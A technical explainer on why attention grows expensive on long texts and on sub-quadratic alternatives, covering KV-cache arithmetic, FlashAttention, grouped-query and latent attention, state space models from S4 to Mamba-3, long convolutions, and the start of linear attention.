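# Sub-quadratic alternatives to attention and what they mean for long-context capability

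## Why does attention become expensive on long texts?

Most large language models use attention to carry information from one place in a text to another. In its standard form, full attention, the model compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Sub-quadratic alternatives to attention are designs in which computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. To limit computation, researchers have tried layers that carry a running memory of fixed size, layers that read only selected parts of the text, and hybrids that keep some full attention among layers that need less computation.

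The computation and memory that attention needs matter when a model has to use a whole codebase, the file of a lawsuit, or the record of its own work over several days, but hardly matter for an email. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) puts 128,000 tokens at 300 to 400 book pages, so a million tokens is about 2,300 to 3,100 pages. At that length, attention accounts for most of the arithmetic and memory that a typical model needs.

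### Inside one layer

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, is a convenient example because its design is ordinary and public. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the version with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers, or weights) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (the number of entries in each vector). Its tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English.

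Every layer first moves information between positions in the text, a step called sequence mixing, and then processes each position alone with a feed-forward network that uses the same weights at every position. In a standard model, attention does the sequence mixing. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this arrangement as the Transformer. Attention takes more computation for the hundred-thousandth token than for the tenth, while the feed-forward network takes the same amount for both.

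Attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query describes what would be useful at that position, the key describes what the position has to offer, and the value is the content itself. Suppose page 3 of a contract defines "Delivery Date" and page 200 uses the term. In a well-trained model, some query on page 200 will have a large dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) with the keys on page 3, so attention will mix the values from page 3 into the vector on page 200.

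For the token at position $t$, with queries and keys of $d_h$ entries, the output is

$$o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The exponential gives a high score far more weight than a middling one. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores leave almost no gradient for training. The sums stop at $t$ so that a model learning to predict the next token has no access to that token. Each layer runs this procedure in several parallel "heads", each with its own queries. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 query heads of size 128 in each layer.

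The exponential depends on the query and key together, so the layer cannot sum over past tokens once and reuse the result for later queries. It has to go through all the old keys again for each new query.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time.

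Attention computation grows quadratically during prefill because the model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. The $n$th token needs $n$ comparisons, so a text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ in total. That is 500,500 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens. In each head, a comparison takes $2d_h$ operations for the dot product and $2d_h$ more to add the weighted value to the output. The rest of the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so its computation only doubles when the text doubles.

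In 2017 this was a good tradeoff. Vaswani and colleagues compared an attention layer, which takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, with a recurrent layer, which takes on the order of $n d^2$. Attention takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, which was usually true of sentences in machine translation. It also let the hardware process all positions at once, while recurrent networks of the time had to process them in order. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, attention takes far more operations than recurrence, even at the largest Llama 3 model's width of 16,384.

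Measured times grow in line with this count. In NVIDIA's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference*, an undated engineering post, the time for attention in prefill roughly quadruples with each doubling of the prompt, once the prompt is long enough that fixed overheads matter little. *No Request Left Behind* (2024), which describes a system for serving long prompts, reports that the number of GPUs needed to meet a fixed response time also quadruples, from 10 at 1 million tokens to 40 at 2 million. Adding hardware can offset this growth, up to a point. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* reports that eight machines together processed a 128,000-token prompt in 5.85 seconds with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, and that doubling the machines halved the time.

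Decode has a different problem. Each new token needs the keys and values of everything before it, and computing them afresh every time would be very wasteful. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the attention cost of writing $n$ tokens that way at order $n^3$. So in practice the model computes each key and value once and stores it. This store is the KV cache. It gains one entry per layer with every token, and the model reads all of it to write the next one. Both the cache and the work per new token therefore grow in proportion to the length so far. (Summed over a long answer, proportional growth comes to a square again. Models that write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer pay the quadratic cost in decode too.)

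Prefill and decode are also limited by different parts of the hardware. Prefill uses each key it loads from memory for thousands of queries, so it is limited by the speed of arithmetic. Decode loads the entire cache to process a single new token, so it is limited by the speed of memory. As Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, an NVIDIA H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, while attention in decode has only one operation to do per byte of a 16-bit cache, or eight if eight query heads share each key. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. The usual way to reduce this waiting is to serve many users at once, so that the weights are read once for all of them, but this doesn't help with the caches because each user has a separate one.

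### The cost for a model with 8 billion parameters

The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, each of size 128. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token adds

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

to the cache. The factors are the key and the value, the layers, the key-value heads, the size of each head, and the bytes. At 1,048,576 tokens ($2^{20}$, the usual meaning of "a million tokens" in this field) the cache comes to 128 GiB. The weights of the model take about 15 GiB, so the notes on the text are more than eight times the size of the model itself.

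For arithmetic, Singh gives the cost of one decode step as $2P + 4 L n_q d_h s$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $n_q$ the number of query heads and $s$ the length of the text so far. The first term is everything except the comparisons, and here it is $2 \times 8$ billion, or 16 billion operations. The second term is $4 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 = 524{,}288$ operations for each token of context. The two are equal when

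$$s = \frac{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}{524{,}288} \approx 30{,}500$$

So at about 30,000 tokens, or less than 100 book pages, attention already takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. Using a different method, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the crossover for a model of typical proportions at eight times the width, or 32,768 tokens for a width of 4,096.

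| Tokens of text | KV cache | Attention relative to the rest, one decode step | Attention operations in prefill | Other operations in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 GiB | 0.27 | 0.02 × 10¹⁵ | 0.13 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 1.1 | 0.28 × 10¹⁵ | 0.52 × 10¹⁵ |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 4.3 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,048,576 | 128 GiB | 34 | 288 × 10¹⁵ | 17 × 10¹⁵ |

Between the last two rows, the text and the cache each grow eightfold, while the attention work in prefill grows 64-fold. The crossover in prefill comes at about 61,000 tokens, later than in decode, because the average token in a prompt has only half the prompt before it.

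The time needed to generate each token depends on the chip. By Singh's figures, an NVIDIA B200 has 192 GB of memory and reads it at up to 8 TB per second. At a million tokens, the weights and cache together take up about 153 GB, so each new token takes at least 19 milliseconds, compared with 2 milliseconds when the cache is nearly empty. In the million-token case, the arithmetic would take about a quarter of a millisecond at the chip's top speed, so memory traffic is what limits generation speed. Reading the cache starts to take longer than reading the weights at 122,500 tokens for one user, but at 3,800 tokens each when a server handles 32 users at once.

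Larger models reach the arithmetic crossover later because the per-token part of the work grows faster with model size than attention does. The same calculation gives about 53,000 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 98,000 for the largest. This is why *How To Scale Your Model* argues that, for large models, the quadratic growth of attention is no great obstacle to training on longer texts. That seems right at 64,000 tokens and a width of about 8,000. But at a million tokens, by the book's own formula, attention takes about 16 times as much computation as everything else.

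### What better engineering changes

Nearly all models now in use run attention far more efficiently than a naive program would. Most of the gain comes from three techniques, none of which changes the quadratic growth in computation as texts get longer.

FlashAttention makes attention faster by reducing traffic to the GPU's main memory, but it does not reduce the number of comparisons. A naive program compares every query with every key and writes the full table of scores to main memory. For 1,048,576 tokens, that table would take 2 TiB for a single head at 16 bits. *Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory* (2021) had already shown that a program can get the same answer without storing the table. The program goes through the keys in pieces and keeps a running total of the weighted values, a running total of the weights, and the largest score so far, which it uses to rescale the earlier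 totals whenever it finds a larger score. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to the GPU by processing each piece in the small, fast memory on the chip. In a test on a GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens, main-memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The number of operations in that test rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion because the method recomputes scores during training instead of storing them. Dao and colleagues prove that the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. The number of operations still grows with the square of the length. Traffic to main memory does too, but with a much smaller constant.

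Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having each group of query heads share one key head and one value head. The Llama in the example uses this design and has 8 key-value heads for 32 query heads. Without sharing, its cache at a million tokens would be 512 GiB. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, converted T5-XXL to this design with 5% of its original training compute. The average score over seven summarization, translation and question-answering tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. Sharing a single key-value head among all query heads was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but the score dropped to 46.6. None of the inputs was longer than 2,048 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about quality on long texts.

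Sharing key-value heads among query heads barely speeds up prefill, because each query head still does its own comparisons. When NVIDIA varied the number of query heads per key-value head from 1 to 64, attention's prefill time changed by less than 1%. Decode time fell by about half each time the group size doubled, although fixed overheads eventually limited the gains at the shorter of the two lengths tested.

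Multi-head latent attention (MLA), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses the cache in another way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the layer multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to produce one short "latent" vector, and caches only that and a small extra key that carries the token's position. Two more matrices expand the latent vector into separate keys and values for all the heads. The model learns the compression and expansion together during training, so it can find a compression that loses little information. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the model's cache takes 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped queries.

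A sevenfold memory saving is valuable, but a text seven times longer cancels it out. The softmax in DeepSeek-V3 still sums over every earlier position, so the computation for attention still grows quadratically with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues, who helped build the model, call this quadratic growth "a formidable challenge" for extremely long contexts.

### Two routes to a lower cost

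To change how computation grows with text length, a model has to stop attending to every earlier token at each step. Zhao and colleagues point to two lines of work that attempt this.

One alternative is to compress the past into a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that the layer updates at each token and uses instead of a KV cache. The computation needed to read a text then grows in proportion to its length, and generating the millionth token takes no more work than generating the thousandth. State space models and linear attention both do this, with different update rules. However, a state of fixed size cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry, as Sebastian Raschka points out in an overview of hybrid models.

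The other approach, sparse attention, stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens but selects only a few for each query and applies the softmax to those. A token that one query skips is still available to the next. But the cache still grows by the same amount per token, and the model needs a way to find the right tokens that takes less computation than comparing the query with all of them.

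## How do state space models and long convolutions process a sequence?

A state space model (SSM) keeps a recurrent state in place of the KV cache and updates it at each token by a linear rule. The rule comes from control theory, where engineers use it to describe how a physical system responds to a signal over time. A language model runs many small copies of it side by side, one for each entry (or "channel") of the token's vector. For one channel, with input $x_t$ at position $t$, the layer computes

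$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t,\qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

The state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers. The matrix $A$ sets how much of the old state is kept and how its entries mix, $B$ writes the new input into the state, and $C$ reads the output from it. The first SSM layers learned $A$, $B$ and $C$ in training and applied the same three at every token.

### One rule, two ways to compute it

The smallest example has a state of one number. With $A = 0.5$, $B = C = 1$ and the input 1, 0, 0, 2, each step halves the state and then adds the new input. The outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 + 2 = 2.125.

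It is possible to get the last output without any state. By the fourth step the first input has gone through three halvings, so it contributes $0.5^3 \times 1 = 0.125$. The zeros contribute nothing and the last input contributes 2, which again makes 2.125. In general,

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} K_j\,x_{t-j},\qquad K_j = C A^j B$$

A sum like this, in which an input's weight depends only on how far back it lies, is called a convolution. The list of weights, here 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, is called the filter. The layer is a long convolution because its filter reaches back to the start of the text.

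In training and prefill, the whole text is available at once, and a step-by-step recurrence would leave most of a GPU idle. A convolution can process all positions in parallel, but computing it directly takes $n(n+1)/2$ multiplications per channel, which grows quadratically with length, as attention does. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduces the work to the order of $n \log n$. It rewrites a sequence as a mixture of waves, so the layer can compute the convolution by multiplying the input and filter at each frequency. The layer pads both with zeros, transforms them, multiplies them, and transforms the result back. For 1,048,576 tokens, $n \log_2 n$ is about 21 million, compared with 550 billion multiplications for the direct method, although the transforms add a constant factor.

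During decoding, the layer switches to the recurrence. It updates $N$ numbers per channel and discards the token, so memory and work per token stay constant. Both forms compute the same function, so their outputs differ only by rounding error.

### How to choose A

The one-number state in this example also retains little information about a long sequence. With $A = 0.5$, the weight of an input falls below one millionth after 20 steps. Setting $A$ very close to 1 makes inputs last longer, but the state then holds little more than their sum, and their order is lost. A larger state could retain more if $A$ were chosen well.

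Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, derived $A$ from an approximation problem. They treated the past input as a curve and asked for the polynomial of degree below $N$ that fits it best. The state holds the polynomial's $N$ coefficients. When new input arrives the best fit changes, and they proved that the coefficients then follow a linear rule, in other words an SSM with a particular $A$ and $B$. If every moment of the past counts equally, the rule for input $f_k$ at step $k$ is

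$$c_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{A}{k}\right)c_k + \frac{1}{k}\,B f_k,\qquad A_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{(2i+1)(2j+1)} & i > j\\ i+1 & i = j\\ 0 & i < j\end{cases}\qquad B_i = \sqrt{2i+1}$$

with $i$ and $j$ counted from 0. For $N = 1$ both $A$ and $B$ equal 1, and the state is simply the running average of the input. A second coefficient adds the overall trend, and further ones add finer detail. The state is a blurred picture of the entire history, and a larger $N$ makes it sharper.

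*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) turned this into a practical layer called S4. S4 drops the factor $1/k$, because a convolution needs the same rule at every step, and training adjusts $A$, starting from the HiPPO matrix. Without the $1/k$, old input does fade. Each SSM also has a learned step size $\Delta$, which converts the continuous equation behind HiPPO into steps from token to token. With a large $\Delta$, more "time" passes per token, so the state changes more.

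The choice of $A$ strongly affects accuracy. In an earlier SSM, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60% to 98%. Gu and colleagues trained SSMs on small color photographs and found that they fitted the training images perfectly whichever matrix they started from. Accuracy on new images, however, differed by more than 15 points, and starting from a random matrix hurt generalization.

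S4's main technical problem was computing the filter, which requires $CA^jB$ for every distance $j$ up to the sequence length $L$. Multiplying by $A$ repeatedly takes on the order of $N^2L$ operations. Powers of a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, are easy to compute, and a change of coordinates can make the HiPPO matrix diagonal. But that change involves numbers as large as $2^{4N/3}$. For $N = 64$ this is about $2^{85}$, so rounding errors would swamp the result.

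S4 avoids this by splitting the HiPPO matrix into a part that is safe to diagonalize and a correction built from two vectors. It then computes the Fourier transform of the filter rather than the filter itself. This replaces the powers of $A$ with a matrix inverse, and the Woodbury identity accounts for the correction to that inverse with little computation. The number of operations falls to about $N + L$, ignoring logarithmic factors. S4 trained up to 30 times faster than its predecessor and used up to 400 times less memory.

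S4 did best on signals. It classified spoken words with 98.3% accuracy from raw audio clips of 16,000 samples, and it was the first model to beat guessing on the hardest task of the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs. It was slightly worse than a Transformer at predicting text but generated it 60 times faster. With about 250 million parameters, S4 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 20.95 on Wikipedia articles, against 20.51 for the Transformer.

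### Hyena

One response to the gap on text was to add multiplications between tokens. H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, computes a query, a key and a value for each token, as attention does, but never compares all pairs. In the notation of Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, it computes

$$z_t = k_t\,(\varphi * v)_t,\qquad y_t = q_t\,(\psi * z)_t$$

where $*$ is a convolution and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are SSM filters, one of them short. The short filter lets neighboring tokens meet in a product, and the long one carries such products forward until a later query multiplies them. All of this still takes $n \log n$ time.

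Like H3, Hyena alternates filters and multiplications, but it doesn't use an SSM to produce the filters. Instead, a small neural network takes a distance $t$ and returns the filter's weight at that distance, and a window that decays with distance then shrinks the weights of distant tokens. The number of parameters in the network doesn't depend on the filter's length. After each filter, a gate multiplies the output elementwise by a vector computed from the current token. H3 is the special case with two rounds of filter and gate, where the filters come from an SSM.

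Poli and colleagues found that a two-round Hyena layer was slower than FlashAttention on short texts, matched its speed somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and was twice as fast at 8,192 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Hyena needs far fewer operations even at lengths where it is slower, but its FFTs use a GPU's arithmetic units much less efficiently than FlashAttention does.

A Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, while a GPT-style Transformer of the same size reached 9.1 with more training computation. Hyena used 18% less. That is a good result for a layer without attention, but the models were small, and the 20% saving reported in the paper is for texts of about 2,000 tokens. The big speedups were measured at very different lengths from the language results.

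Long filters are harder to use during decoding. An SSM filter has an equivalent recurrence, so the layer can discard old inputs. A filter generated by a neural network generally has no exact recurrence of small size, so the layer must keep all earlier inputs in memory, and computing the millionth token takes a million multiplications per channel for each filter. In their comparison of layer types, Gu and colleagues list the work per generated token as proportional to length for a convolution and constant for a recurrence.

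The memory can exceed that of attention. A two-round Hyena layer as wide as the 8-billion-parameter Llama would store $2 \times 4{,}096 = 8{,}192$ numbers per token, while each layer of that Llama stores 2,048 per token because its attention heads share keys and values. One way to reduce the memory is to fit an SSM to the filter after training. Any sufficiently well-behaved convolution can be written as an SSM, but an SSM with a small state may only approximate it.

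### Choosing what to keep

A deeper limitation of both S4 and Hyena is that their filters weight a token only by its distance. In the example with $A = 0.5$, the first input has a weight of 0.125 at the fourth step whether it is the defendant's name or a comma, and regardless of the tokens in between.

Gu and Dao (2023) used two toy tasks in *Mamba* to isolate the limitation of fixed filters. In ordinary copying, the model has to repeat some tokens after a fixed delay, which a fixed filter does easily by putting all its weight at that distance. In Selective Copying, the tokens to repeat are scattered randomly among filler tokens, so no single distance works and the layer has to decide by content which tokens enter its state.

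S4 without gates scored 18.3% on Selective Copying. Adding H3's gates raised the score to 57.0%, and Hyena scored 30.1%. The gates depend on content, but they act at one position at a time and do not change how information moves between positions. When Gu and Dao replaced S4 with a layer whose update rule depends on the token, the score rose to 97.0% without gates and 99.7% in the H3 design. The comparison is convincing because the surrounding network stayed the same.

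That layer is the core of Mamba. It computes $B$, $C$ and the step size $\Delta$ from each token by learned linear maps, so the rule becomes

$$h_t = \bar A_t\,h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t,\qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

$\bar B_t$ is the token's $B_t$ scaled by the step size $\Delta_t$. The matrix $A$ is fixed and diagonal, with negative entries, but its effect varies with $\Delta_t$, which multiplies it. When $\Delta_t$ is near zero, $\bar A_t$ is near 1 and the token leaves the state almost unchanged, whereas a large $\Delta_t$ erases the old state and replaces it with the token. $B_t$ and $C_t$ give finer control over what enters the state and what is read from it.

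The simplest case makes this concrete. With $N = 1$, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the rule reduces to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the token. For the input 1, 0, 0, 2, the gates 1, 0, 0, 0 leave the state at 1, so the first token survives in full however long the filler is. The gates 1, 0, 0, 1 leave it at 2. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM and GRU used gates of this kind, and *HiPPO* had already derived them as the $N = 1$ case of its own theory. Mamba's contribution was to combine them with a much larger state, and to make that fast.

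### The parallel scan

A rule that changes with every token no longer has one filter, so the FFT is of no use. Fortunately, a recurrence can run in parallel too. Each step turns the state $h$ into $ah + b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend only on the token, so the layer can compute all of them in advance. Two steps in a row again have this form:

$$(a_1, b_1)\ \text{then}\ (a_2, b_2)\ =\ (a_1a_2,\ a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

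The four steps of the example are (0.5, 1), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2). One processor merges the first two into (0.25, 0.5) while another merges the last two into (0.25, 2). Merging these results gives (0.0625, 0.25 × 0.5 + 2), whose second entry is again 2.125. This works because merging is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't change the result. In *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi (2026) verify this property for a similar layer. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so a million tokens take a few dozen rounds instead of a million steps. In *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) had already used such a scan for an SSM with a fixed rule and matched the efficiency of S4.

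The remaining obstacle was memory traffic, because the state is $N$ times as large as the input and writing it to the GPU's main memory at every position would be slow. Mamba keeps the state in the small, fast memory on the chip, writes only the results to main memory, and recomputes the states during training instead of storing them. FlashAttention uses the same method, and according to Gu and Dao the two use about the same amount of memory in training.

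Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi found that, at 4,096 tokens, a recurrent layer used 79% less memory than a plain attention implementation but no less than an optimized one. Their models had only 11 million parameters, so the experiment mostly shows how much a reported saving depends on the baseline.

Mamba was the first model without attention to match a well-tuned Transformer on text, at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. The 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on six language tests. Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, averaged 59.1% at 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% at 6.9 billion. Pythia used an older training recipe, so the comparison with a modern recipe at smaller sizes is fairer.

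Gu and Dao also report that Mamba's predictions on DNA and audio kept improving as the context grew to a million tokens, but they trained the language models in the Pythia comparison on texts of 2,048 tokens.

### Mamba-2: a simpler rule and a larger state

GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices. These units perform most of the computation in attention, but Mamba's scan doesn't use them. Dao and Gu (2024) changed the Mamba layer in *Transformers are SSMs* so that it could use them.

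Mamba lets each of the $N$ entries of a channel's state decay at its own rate. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads of 64 or 128 and gives each head a single decay $a_t$ per token, a number between 0 and 1. A head's state is an $N \times P$ matrix, where $P$ is the number of channels in the head, and every entry is multiplied by $a_t$ at each step. This restriction makes the layer a form of linear attention with a decay.

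Because the decay is simple, the layer can process the text in chunks. Within each chunk, it computes a table of scores between all pairs of tokens, much like attention without the softmax, and reduces each score according to the decays between the two tokens. This computation is quadratic only in the chunk length. The layer passes only the state from one chunk to the next. A text of 16,384 tokens in chunks of 128 takes 128 of these steps, and nearly all the remaining computation is matrix multiplication.

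Mamba-2's method ran 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's scan and allowed a state 8 times as large with little slowdown. Its layer matched FlashAttention-2's speed at about 2,000 tokens and was 6 times faster at 16,000. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 also outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba after training on the same number of tokens.

Even the larger state is small next to a long KV cache. For a layer as wide as those in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with the usual doubling of the width inside the layer and $N = 128$, the state holds $8{,}192 \times 128 = 1{,}048{,}576$ numbers, or 2 MiB at 16 bits. The KV cache for one layer of that Llama reaches the same size after 512 tokens.

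Dao and Gu describe the simplification as a slight loss of expressive power in exchange for faster training. The later Mamba-3 paper, which they also co-wrote, reports that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when both use the same resources for decoding. An outside comparison, *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), also points to a weakness. It tested 400-million-parameter hybrids trained on code, each with three attention layers out of 24, and varied the type of recurrent layer used in the rest. xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, came first, and Mamba-2 came behind both it and Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention layer. Some of the researchers developed xLSTM, and the gaps shrank with more training data.

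### Mamba-3: three changes aimed at decode

In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to control theory for improvements. They started from decoding efficiency, which matters more now that models write long chains of reasoning and work as agents.

Their first change concerns discretization, the conversion of the continuous equation into steps. Mamba and Mamba-2 in effect assume that the input holds its newest value throughout the interval between two tokens. Mamba-3 uses a weighted mix of the values at both ends:

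$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\left[\lambda_t u_t + (1-\lambda_t)\,\alpha_t u_{t-1}\right],\qquad u_t = B_t x_t,\quad \alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}$$

The layer computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When $\lambda_t = 1$, the term in $u_{t-1}$ disappears and the rule is the same as Mamba-2's. Otherwise, each update writes a blend of the current token and the previous one, which amounts to a convolution of width two inside the recurrence.

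The second change makes the state complex-valued. A decay between 0 and 1 can only shrink the state, but multiplying by a complex number can also rotate it. Suppose a layer has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If each 1 turns the state by half a circle, the state's direction gives the answer. Mamba-3 solves this task, while Mamba-2 does no better than chance. In practice, the program avoids complex arithmetic by rotating pairs of entries in $B$ and $C$ by angles that depend on the tokens. This is very close to how most Transformers mark token positions.

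The third change is a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) form. To generate one token, an SSM layer reads its whole state from memory but does only about 2.5 operations per byte, so the processor is mostly idle while data loads, as it is in attention. Mamba-2 updates each head's state with the product of one column $B_t$ and one row $x_t$. The MIMO form uses four of each, so it does about four times as much arithmetic on a state of the same size, using time when the processor would otherwise be idle.

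For the main comparison, Lahoti and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | Perplexity | Average accuracy on language tests | Time of one decode step in the layer, state size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | – |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 0.203 ms |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% | 0.257 ms |
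| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% | 0.156 ms |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 10.24 | 57.6% | 0.179 ms |

In a separate series at 440 million parameters, the MIMO version with a state size of 64 matched Mamba-2 with 128. Reading the state takes most of the time in decoding, so halving the state roughly halves the delay. The accuracy gains are modest but fairly consistent across four model sizes. However, the MIMO version slows training, by about a factor of two in the layer itself.

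The paper also compares complete models. With 16,384 tokens, Mamba-2 took a third longer in prefill than Llama-3.2-1B, a slightly smaller Transformer running on well-optimized serving software. For prefill and decode of the same length together, Mamba-2 was 6.5 times faster. Its advantage in this test came entirely from decoding, so a layer that is 6 times faster than attention on its own does not necessarily make the whole model faster at processing a prompt of that length.

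All these models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, so the table provides little evidence about long contexts. The Transformer was also clearly better at retrieving facts from the text, which is why Lahoti and colleagues expect layers like theirs to be used mainly in hybrids.

### Where convolutions survive

Content-dependent recurrences have largely displaced long convolutions in language models. One exception is StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that Together AI released in late 2023, which combines Hyena layers with attention layers. It addresses the decoding problem by expressing its filters as SSMs, so that they can run as recurrences.

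Evo, a 2024 DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, uses the same design and reads up to 131,072 bases, with one token per base. Evo 2 (2025) extended this to a million bases, with filters of several lengths. Genomes probably suit this approach better than prose does. The sequences are extremely long and each base carries very little information, so it matters more to keep the computation per token low.

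Short convolutions are used much more widely than long ones. Mamba, Mamba-2 and most linear-attention layers begin with a filter over a few neighboring tokens, which adds immediate context to each token's vector before the recurrence starts. A filter this short is easy to run during decoding because the layer has to store only the last few inputs.

Mamba-3 works without the short convolution that many researchers thought recurrent models needed. In a test at 440 million parameters, using its new discretization and adding learned constants to $B$ and $C$ lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 15.72. Putting the short convolution back raised it slightly, to 15.85.

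Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) instead kept the short convolution and removed the recurrence. LFM2 is a family of small models for phones and laptops. Most of its layers multiply the input by a gate, apply a filter of width three, and multiply by a second gate. This is close to H3 or Hyena without the long filter. The remaining layers, 6 of 16 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model and 8 of 30 in the 2.6-billion-parameter model, use full attention with grouped queries.

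Liquid AI found this design with an automated search that measured speed and memory on actual devices and quality on more than 50 tests. The search could also choose S4, Mamba, Mamba-2 and several kinds of linear attention, but adding them did not improve overall quality at the same speed and memory, and usually made the models slower or larger. On a Samsung phone with a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 generated 55.5 tokens per second, compared with 37.8 for Llama-3.2-1B.

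This weakens the case for recurrent layers, because it suggests that in some hybrids the attention layers handle all the distant tokens and the other layers only need to mix nearby ones. But the search covered small models serving one user, with contexts of at most 32,000 tokens. At that length, the caches of six attention layers are still small enough to be practical. At a million tokens they would be about 30 times as large, and designers would have much more reason to move work from attention into a fixed-size state.

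## How does linear attention store the past in a fixed-size matrix?

Linear attention keeps the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention but drops the softmax, which forces full attention to revisit the old keys for each new query. Without the softmax, the layer can combine past keys and values once in a fixed-size matrix, called its recurrent state, and use that matrix for every later query.

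### From softmax to a running matrix

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from a general description of attention as a weighted average of values, where each weight measures how similar a key is to the query. Softmax attention measures similarity by $\exp(q\cdot k)$, leaving out the scaling. They replaced this with $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function that turns a vector into a list of positive numbers, or features. The output becomes

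$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\left(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_j)\right)v_j}{\sum_{j\le t}\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_j)}$$

The same $\phi(q_t)$ appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum. The numerator is then

$$\Big(\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top\Big)^{\!\top}\phi(q_t)$$

The term $\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top$ is an outer product, a table of every entry of the key's features multiplied by every entry of the value. The sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the layer can add each token's table to a running total as the token arrives. A second running total, a single vector, supplies the denominator.

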